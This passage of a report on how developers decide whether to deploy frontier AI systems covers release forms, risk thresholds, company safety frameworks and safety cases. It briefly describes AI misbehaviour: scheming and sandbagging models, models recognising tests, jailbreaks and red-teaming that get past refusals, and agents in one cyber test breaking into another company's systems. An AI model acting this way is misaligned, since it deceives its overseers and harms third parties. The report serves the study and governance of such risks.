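# Criteria for deciding whether a frontier AI system is safe to deploy

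## What a deployment decision is and what has to be decided

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose AI model, or a product built on one, that is among the most capable of its time. Its developer deploys it by making it available to the company's own staff (internal deployment) or to people outside the company (external deployment). Someone must first make the go or no-go decision, which is whether to proceed, refuse, or proceed only under stated conditions.

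Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that much of the danger to the public could come from a small number of deployment decisions. They also point out that a company that deploys a system necessarily accepts some risk. For instance, it might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the system's help.

The decision is harder for frontier systems than for most products because they have no short list of uses to test. The maker of a medical device, for example, can state what the device is for and test it for that use. Other companies also adapt frontier systems, connect them to their own tools and resell them for use in settings that the developer never tested.

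### Forms of release

Developers usually choose among several levels of access rather than simply deciding whether to release a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed to fully open, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Five forms of release cover most go or no-go decisions. The last concerns the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model.

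| Form of release | Who can use the system | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Access, at any time |
| Limited testing | Selected outsiders, usually for a set period | Access, when the test ends or earlier |
| Restricted access | Approved customers, through the developer's servers | Access, one customer at a time |
| General access | Anyone who signs up, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Access, at the price of disruption to customers |
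| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the files | Nothing that others have already copied |

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can revoke access, limit how much each customer uses and watch for misuse. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and users can remove the safeguards. Solaiman judged restrictions on who can download the weights unreliable, because researchers share files with one another, though she allowed that they are still a barrier. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to prevent and trace, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions*. But open weights also let outside researchers study a model closely and spread power beyond a few large companies.

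Whether a deployment can be reversed also depends on keeping the model's weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by offering a version on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) concludes that merely possessing some models may be dangerous if the developer cannot prevent the weights from being stolen.

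A deployment that the developer can reverse may still have large effects. *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from its accessibility. An open-weight model may go unused because few people have the hardware to run it, while a closed model with a simple interface can reach a mass audience, including bad actors. The developer can later end access to the closed model, but cannot undo what people did with it in the meantime.

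The UK government advises deploying in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones, so that harm shows up while there is still time to act. OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019, releasing its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. For AI in public services, *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026) proposes graded verdicts instead of a pass or fail: not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment.

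Two deployment decisions are easy to overlook. One is whether to give an existing model new powers, such as tools or internet access, which the UK government treats as a separate stage. The other is whether to deploy a model internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, yet outsiders know far less about how they decide to do so than about their public releases.

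### The risk-management sequence

Risk management standards differ in detail but follow the same sequence of steps. Ziosi and colleagues take theirs largely from ISO 31000, the general international standard, and apply it to frontier AI. A single example, which this report combines from their paper and one by Koessler and colleagues, can illustrate all the steps.

1. Set criteria. The decision-maker fixes in advance how much risk is acceptable. A criterion might be that the likelihood of criminals using the system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.
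2. Identify. Analysts list the ways in which harm could come about. In one of them, a ransomware gang of moderate means uses the system to collect the email addresses of small firms, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages.
3. Analyse. They estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, from test results, incident reports and studies of how much the system helps people who try to do such things.
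4. Evaluate. They compare the estimate with the criteria from the first step.
5. Mitigate. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards, which are measures that lower the chance or severity of harm, such as training the model to refuse, limiting access or monitoring use.
6. Reassess. The analysts estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and compare it with the criteria again.

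The developer decides whether to deploy after comparing the system's risk with the criteria. If the risk is acceptable, the developer can release the system. If it is not, the developer can add safeguards and repeat the assessment, choose a narrower form of release, delay, or cancel the deployment. The process continues after release, because monitoring may reveal a problem that calls for a rollback. Developers cannot roll back open weights, which is a good reason to require stronger evidence before an open-weight release than before a hosted one.

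The order also matters, because a company that decides how much risk is acceptable only after seeing its results will be tempted to set the limit just above them. Koessler and colleagues list protection against this motivated reasoning as one of the main arguments for setting limits in advance.

The ransomware criterion above limits marginal risk, which is the increase in risk over a baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using several baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. If the only requirement is that each release add little risk over the last, total risk can rise a lot without any single decision looking wrong.

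### Where the term "go/no-go" comes from

Writers on frontier AI usually trace the term "go/no-go decision" to *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk-management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. NIST uses the term more narrowly than later writers do. The framework divides risk management into four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Mapping means describing the system's purpose, setting and likely effects. NIST says organisations that have finished mapping should know enough to make an "initial go/no-go decision" on designing, building or deploying the system.

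That decision comes before Measure, the function that contains the testing, so "go/no-go" refers to an early judgement about whether to take on a project. The decision that resembles a release decision comes later, under Manage, where the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST does not call this later decision "go/no-go".

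The meaning of "go/no-go" has since shifted towards release. In its July 2024 companion profile for generative AI, NIST uses the term for deployment approval and suggests setting minimum thresholds for it. In the same year Koessler and colleagues, citing the 2023 framework, applied the term both to releasing a model and to starting a large training run. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a score for whether a company has defined protocols for its go/no-go decisions.

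The phrase appeared in AI guidance before NIST's 2023 framework, though that framework is the common reference point. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), a guide for makers of medical AI, cites a 2021 document in which the Software Alliance, an industry body, makes company leadership accountable for "go/no-go" decisions on high-risk systems.

### Tests, documents and thresholds

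In risk management, "evaluation" means comparing risk with criteria, but in AI it nearly always means a repeatable test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as a scored set of hacking tasks. Red-teaming is less scripted. People act as adversaries and look for ways to misuse the system or break its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues describe a public competition that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on models already in use from seven developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

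Red-teaming can prove that a vulnerability exists, but a team that finds none may only have lacked skill or time. Evaluations run before deployment also do not always predict real-world behaviour, according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as reported in CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

Developers usually publish the results in a model card or system card alongside the release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls model cards the main way to disclose a model's capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and safeguards. A system card does the same for the whole product, including filters and other components around the model. Both documents report on the deployment decision, but neither is enough on its own to justify it.

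Decision-makers need thresholds to compare test results against. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers required safeguards or a refusal to deploy, for example the ability to give a novice working help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that the decision-maker will accept; NIST's term is "risk tolerance". Other industries set numerical risk thresholds. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

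A dangerous ability does harm only when somebody has the motive, means and opportunity to use it, so a capability threshold measures risk only indirectly. Ziosi and colleagues object that it shows harm is possible but tends to leave out context, such as how many capable attackers there are. A risk threshold addresses harm directly but depends on an estimate of the risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider present estimates highly unreliable. They propose using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds a safety margin, which keeps the model some distance from the threshold in case the tests understated its abilities, it improves later or users get round the safeguards.

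### Three questions and five dimensions

The question of whether a system is safe enough to deploy often gets mixed up with whether deploying it is lawful and whether it is worthwhile. NIST's framework covers all three separately. Under it, organisations should show that residual risk does not exceed their tolerance, understand and manage their legal obligations, and examine benefits and costs, including whether a non-AI alternative would work.

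The answers can differ. A system might pass every safety test even though its developer had no right to use some of the training data. A dangerous system might be lawful, since few jurisdictions have begun to make risk management a legal requirement. A safe, lawful system may do only what a cheaper tool already does.

Keeping the questions apart is hard, partly because standards define risk differently. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects, so a company that follows it starts weighing benefits before it asks whether deployment is worthwhile. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the standard for product safety, counts only harm. Koessler and colleagues also count only harm, but they consider benefits when choosing how much risk to accept, so their judgement of what is "safe enough" depends partly on what the system is good for. It seems better to make that judgement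 openly than to leave it implicit in a numerical threshold.

A wider way of dividing up the decision uses five dimensions:

- The technical dimension covers what the system can do, how it fails and how well its safeguards hold. Can a determined user get past them and obtain real help with a cyberattack?
- The legal dimension is about compliance with the law wherever people will use the system, and about liability when things go wrong. Did the developer have the right to train on the data it used?
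- Economic criteria look at who gains and who pays, through prices, jobs and competition. Would the release displace workers in some occupation faster than they can find other work?
- Political criteria deal with shifts of power among companies, governments and citizens. Would one company end up with influence that nobody can check?
- The social dimension takes in effects on everyday life, on trust and on the treatment of different groups. Are the safeguards as good in a language with few speakers as they are in English?

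The boundaries between the five dimensions are loose. For example, the language question is a social one, but a technical test can answer it, and the tests so far tend to show that models are less safe in languages with little training data. There is also no standard list of dimensions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) uses a different set of five: risk, alignment, externality, control and auditability.

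People who agree on all these terms still disagree about what the decision should rest on. Some think it is enough to test for dangerous capabilities and apply safeguards that match the results. Others think the developer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Reviewers would then have to examine it before release. The broadest position is that a system should meet a fixed set of technical, legal, economic, political and social criteria, because a release can do serious damage that neither capability tests nor a safety case would cover.

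## Deciding by dangerous capabilities and safeguards

The narrowest of the three positions bases the safety decision on a few severe harms. It sets thresholds for the capabilities needed to cause those harms and requires safeguards for any system that crosses one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have each adopted a form of this approach, and each publishes its rules in a document known as a frontier safety framework.

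### The case for a narrow test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an unusually explicit account of which harms belong on the short list. The company tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: analysts can identify a causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
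- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody would have a feasible way to remedy it.

Much of the argument depends on the last criterion. A company can correct many faults after release by retraining the model or closing accounts, but it cannot undo an epidemic. It therefore makes sense to stop a release only for harms that nobody can repair later. OpenAI still addresses lesser harms through other parts of its safety work, and it sets a high threshold so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size.

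A measurable threshold gives people something definite to check. If a company has written down that a model must not help a novice make a known pathogen, its staff and outside critics can argue about test results instead of general impressions. Writing the threshold before the model exists also guards against motivated reasoning.

Anthropic reasoned similarly in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) describes the policy as a set of if-then commitments: if a model passed a threshold, stricter safeguards would automatically follow. People can accept such a rule without agreeing on how dangerous AI will become, which is part of its appeal. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help build a weapon should expect the rule to impose very little burden.

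Testing for a few capabilities is also more practical now that OpenAI releases models more often than it used to. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, but a full inquiry into every effect of a release could not.

### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI tracks three categories of capability and sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, while one at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm that has no ready precedent.

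| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
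| AI self-improvement | Has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or cuts the time for a new generation of model to a fifth of what it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

The procedure covers new public models, powerful agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that only OpenAI's staff will use, and changes in how the company offers an existing model, such as publishing its weights.

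OpenAI first tests what a skilled attacker could get from a model. It runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, using the model's highest settings and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). The tests for biological weapons cover five stages, from forming the idea to releasing the agent. For each automated test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that would suggest the model may have crossed the actual capability threshold.

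The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. OpenAI describes the finding as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, so the scores alone do not determine it.

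OpenAI's requirements depend on the category of capability. A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment. The High level in cybersecurity also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In self-improvement, the High level requires only security controls, such as tighter limits on access to the model. If a model reaches the Critical level in any of the three categories, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

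To choose safeguards, staff list the ways the harm could occur in the proposed deployment, match each with a safeguard, and decide how to measure how well the safeguard works and how well it must work. To address the risk from malicious users, they may argue that the model resists attempts to extract the capability, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. To address the risk from a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, they may argue that it cannot act alone, that its values or obedience to instructions would prevent the harm, that overseers would stop it, or that it lacks the permissions to do damage.

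OpenAI used to check safeguards by running the capability tests again with the safeguards switched on. It now calls that approach flawed. A model that refuses every test question may still help someone who knows how to get round the refusal. Newer kinds of evidence include how long the company takes to fix a newly found jailbreak (a prompt that defeats a model's refusals) and how many accounts a red team can open without detection.

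All of this goes into a Safeguards Report with an estimate of the residual risk. The advisory group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose alternatives. OpenAI's leadership then decides.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says in the accompanying notice that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer document covers cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses numbered tiers instead of High and Critical, and it commits OpenAI to writing down why it finds a model's risk acceptable and what could make that justification fail.

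### The Critical level in practice

In 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the Preparedness Framework before it had one. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged the need for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

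OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the finding. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it assembled a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attack chains against both.

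The threshold worked as an alarm. OpenAI had defined the Critical level more than a year earlier, and in August the company acted before it had proof that Astra had reached that level. It delayed parts of the model's development and release. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, though partly because of a separate incident in which agents running one of its cyber tests broke into another company's systems.

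The threshold was much less useful as a standard for release, because OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need. It published its requirements piecemeal in August and September, when it already had the model. That weakens the claim that this method sets its rules in advance. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no new edition of the framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026.

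OpenAI, which has one of the most detailed threshold procedures, no longer relies on thresholds and safeguards alone. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public.

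### How the other companies differ

Anthropic has moved further from fixed thresholds than OpenAI has. Its original policy paired levels of capability with required sets of protections, called AI Safety Levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the automatic pause.

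Part of Anthropic's explanation was a basic problem with the method. According to TuttoTech, the company's models had come close to important thresholds, but it could not establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, also argued that stopping while less careful developers carried on could leave the world less safe.

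Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a published roadmap of planned safety work and a regular assessment of overall risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on a series of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways those claims could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes.

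The comparison below uses the 2025 editions of the Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so either may have changed since.

| Company and edition | Risks tracked | What a crossed threshold triggers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | High: safeguards or security controls, depending on the category. Critical: a halt to development until a standard for safeguards exists | Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report |
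| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misalignment in high-stakes settings | No automatic pause | Risk Reports that argue from claims to an overall level of risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Stronger security for the weights, and a review before release | Early-warning tests, then a safety case |
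| Meta, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | High: no release until safeguards reduce the risk. Critical: a halt to development | Threat scenarios and tests of how far the model helps an attacker |

Under these editions, Google DeepMind would have to examine a highly manipulative model before release, whereas OpenAI and Meta have no threshold for manipulation. Three of the companies cover models that could automate AI research, but Meta's two categories do not. The danger to the public does not depend on who built the model, so it is hard to see a safety reason for these differences.

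Companies also use different baselines. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the help available from 2021 tools, and this baseline stays fixed as technology improves. Meta reserves its Critical level for a model that would uniquely enable one of its threat scenarios, so the same ability could be rated lower once other tools offered it.

The documents also differ in how firmly they bind the company. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the August Risk Report records new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A threshold based on a mistaken idea of the danger should change, but a company isn't bound by a threshold it can rewrite as its models approach it. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version is a plan of action and should not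 be treated as a set of commitments. Holden Karnofsky defended the change in his personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replying in effect that the earlier versions had never been as binding as people assumed, because Anthropic had always kept the right to revise them.

A company that drops an automatic pause can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up.

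### Deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds

None of this explains why a threshold should sit at one level of capability and not another. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues proposed using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out what level of capability would produce that much risk. Starting from risk also allows the company to treat biological and cyber dangers consistently.

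As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 100 people a year attempt a biological attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The chance of a successful attack in a given year is then about 0.1%. If the risk threshold allows an increase of 0.1 percentage points, a model available to all 100 people may at most double each person's chance of success. The capability threshold should therefore be set where tests indicate a doubling.

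If safeguards stop 90 of the 100 attackers from getting any help, the model could multiply the other ten's chances by 11 before the total risk reached the same limit. The number of attackers matters just as much. With 1,000 attackers and no safeguards, the yearly chance starts at about 1%, and the model may raise each attacker's chance by only a tenth.

The exercise makes explicit the assumptions that a capability threshold alone leaves unstated, including how many people would attempt an attack and how many the safeguards would stop. Nobody knows the number of attackers to within a factor of ten, which shows why Koessler and colleagues distrust current risk estimates. They would give these estimates a more direct role if they became more reliable, and they think regulators should ultimately set the limits.

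Since 2024 companies have begun to discuss risk somewhat more directly. OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm for three of its four categories. The framework counts risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in a single incident, but it does not give a figure for the probability OpenAI would accept. Anthropic's Risk Report likewise expresses its main conclusions in words such as "unlikely" and "low".

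There is little evidence that OpenAI derived its capability thresholds in the way Koessler and colleagues recommend. Its two documents define severe harm very differently, one starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries and the other at 50 deaths. Yet the top two tiers for biology and cybersecurity in the newer document repeat the older High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. If OpenAI had derived the thresholds from a limit on risk, one would expect it to have changed them when it changed the definition of harm so much, or at least to have explained why it kept them.

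### Margins and levels of assurance

OpenAI accepts in principle that it needs a safety margin. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. But the 2025 framework does not specify how far a model must stay from a threshold. The 2026 document refers to "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example: OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out.

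That is a sensible precaution, and OpenAI followed it with Astra in August, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to count. If the indicative threshold on some test were 60% and a model scored 58%, neither document would determine what should happen, and the advisory group would have to use its judgement. A margin fixed in advance would remove some of that discretion, but it would also impose safeguards on some models that did not need them. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including defending computer systems.

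OpenAI notes that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that doing well on them does not establish that a model has crossed the threshold. Automated tests are therefore most useful for clearing weaker models. Once a model gets nearly everything right, as Astra did on ExploitBench, the decision rests on expert judgement, which makes the method less objective when the stakes are higher.

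The safeguards have the same gap. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is generally critical, though it finds the 2025 version better than its predecessor. It objects that the sections on safeguards state no level of assurance and so commit the company to little. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and classifiers and account monitoring provide further protection. But the framework gives no figure for how many attempts may succeed before the risk is no longer "sufficiently" minimised, so an outsider cannot tell whether 91.5% was comfortably above the requirement or whether there was a numerical requirement at all.

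### Persuasion and other harms without a threshold

A short list of severe harms excludes some risks by design, and persuasion is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked it as one of four categories, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Under that version, OpenAI could not deploy a model that still scored above "medium" in any category after safeguards, so a model could have failed on persuasion alone.

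The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework removed the persuasion category. OpenAI said that many of the problems call for society-wide solutions, and that persuasion risks do not meet its criteria for inclusion, which require a specific kind of severe harm. It moved the subject to its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations. It also supported state laws on labelling AI-generated content.

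OpenAI did not say in detail which of the five criteria persuasion fails. The more likely ones are severity, which OpenAI counts in casualties and dollars, and the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Measurability seems less likely, since OpenAI had already rated models on persuasion. A manipulated election need not kill anyone, and people can lose trust in what they read slowly, with no single moment when the loss becomes a catastrophe. The criteria exclude harms of this kind, however large they grow.

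Harmful manipulation returned as a category in the 2026 document, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy legal requirements. The company defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and campaigns to manipulate public opinion. However, OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers, so there is no threshold for a model to cross. It estimates severity and probability for other categories but not for this one. OpenAI suggests that monitoring after deployment may deal with these risks better than tests beforehand.

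OpenAI has a point about monitoring, because the success of an influence operation depends on its accounts, audience and timing, which a test of the model alone does not measure. Investigators watching real use can find actual campaigns. But Google DeepMind's decision to set a capability level for harmful manipulation suggests that testing before release is at least worth attempting, and the two methods can work together. Monitoring also cannot protect an election that has already taken place, and it is not an option for models with open weights.

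## Deciding by a safety case

A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when a system needs safeguards, but must then judge for itself whether the evidence for those safeguards is good enough. Supporters of safety cases would require the developer to argue in writing that the evidence is good enough, and have a reviewer look for flaws in the argument. Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, think developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that they do not pose unacceptable risk. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If its tests find nothing alarming but it cannot explain why that makes the system safe to release, it should not release the system.

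Safety cases are much older than frontier AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to aviation, cars, health care and high-rise buildings. British regulations of 1992 require offshore energy companies to produce them.

The main argument for using a safety case for frontier AI is that someone always has to reason from test results to a conclusion about a particular deployment. A model may fail a hacking test because it cannot hack or because the test was badly designed, and if the company publishes only the score, outsiders have to guess which explanation it believed. When the company writes down its reasoning, critics can point to the exact step that fails. Outside criticism is useful because the company wants to release its product and will tend to notice the evidence in favour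 of doing so.

Safety cases also suit a regulator that does not yet know what rules to write, because it can set a goal and leave each company to show how it has met that goal. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) recommends adding safety cases to the threshold method rather than replacing it. Critics had found the companies' frameworks too vague, too narrow and too hard for outsiders to check. Pistillo proposes that companies commit to making safety cases at set milestones in development and deployment, then use what they learn to choose safeguards and revise their policies.

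### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "nobody outside the company can use this model". Evidence is a record that bears on a claim, such as a test result or an audit. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one. Authors usually draw a safety case as a tree with the main claim at the top, in a notation such as Claims Argument Evidence (CAE) or Goal Structuring Notation.

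Suppose a company has a model that is good at finding software flaws and wants to offer it to 300 vetted security firms on its own servers for six months. Its top claim might be that the release will not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion by more than 0.1 percentage points. It could support this claim with three sub-claims. The table's last column gives a defeater for each, a specific doubt that would undermine that sub-claim if left unresolved.

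| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the 300 firms will use the model | An audit of the company's logins and of its security for the weights | The audit did not cover security at the firms |
| If someone at a firm tries to use the model for an attack, the company will stop them in time | Monitoring caught all 40 attempts in a red-team exercise | Real insiders may be better than the red team at making misuse look like normal work |
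| The model will not attack anything on its own initiative | It kept to its instructions in 2,000 simulated tasks | The model may have recognised the simulation |

The argument joining these sub-claims to the top claim is that an attack would have to come from an outsider, an insider or the model itself. A reviewer should check whether that list is complete. For example, an honest employee who connects the model to the wrong network by mistake fits none of the three. That doubt is a defeater for the argument even if all three sub-claims are true.

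Even if real insiders behaved exactly like the red team, the red-team result would also show only that the miss rate is probably below about 7%. A monitoring system that missed 7% of attempts would catch 40 in a row about one time in twenty. The company still has to argue that a 7% miss rate, given the number of insiders likely to try, would keep the risk within the limit in its top claim.

The company can respond to a defeater by gathering more evidence, changing the system, or narrowing the claim, for instance by offering the model only to firms whose security it has audited. If some doubt remains, someone should estimate the risk it represents and openly accept or reject that risk.

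### How a reviewer uses Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and reviewing safety cases. Its standard is that a case should leave the reader with "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe how outsiders can use the method to review a frontier AI company's case. They recommend that reviewers set out to show that the system is *not* safe to deploy, because its authors will have spent months looking for reasons to think that it is. The main steps are:

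1. Fix the scope. Establish which decision the case supports, which risks it covers and how long it will remain valid.
2. Define the harm. A claim that a system will not cause "severe harm" cannot be checked until someone says how much harm counts as severe.
3. Model the system and its setting. Find out whether the case covers the model alone or also its tools, memory and filters, and who will use it for what.
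4. Check the logic. Ask whether the sub-claims, if true, would establish the claim above them.
5. List the defeaters, going through the argument one element at a time.
6. Weigh the evidence behind each claim.
7. Write counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the case fails to justify its conclusion.

Reviewers should also decide how rigorous the case needs to be, which depends on how bad the harm could be, how exposed people are to it, and how easily anyone could control it once it began. They should form their own view on these questions before reading the developer's, so that the developer's framing does not limit what they consider.

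A reviewer weighs evidence by comparing how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and the model then fails a test for it. A model without the ability would fail 95% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, failure is 19 times as likely when the ability is absent, and the reviewer should be 95% confident that the model lacks it. But a capable model might also fail because the testers gave it poor tools or because it underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). If these problems would make a capable model fail 60% of the time, the reviewer should be only about 61% confident.

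### DeepMind's case and its reviewers

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a new model. DeepMind argued that the model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. Because the claim was about ability, DeepMind did not need to prove that the model's goals were good.

DeepMind's conclusion follows from two claims. The first is that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge about itself and its deployment that it can use to pursue its goals. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind supports the second claim with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

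Six reviewers, including Barrett and Bloomfield, each worked on the case about one day a week for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield co-created Assurance 2.0, so the team was not a neutral judge of how well the method works. However, readers can check most of the team's findings without relying on the method.

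Barrett and colleagues liked the safety case's clear claim about ability because it avoids the harder problem of proving alignment. They thought the tests were thoughtful and commended DeepMind for making them public. They also found the case unusually explicit about its structure, and about some of the doubts that might defeat it, compared with most companies' public justifications for deploying frontier models.

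#### Scope and definitions

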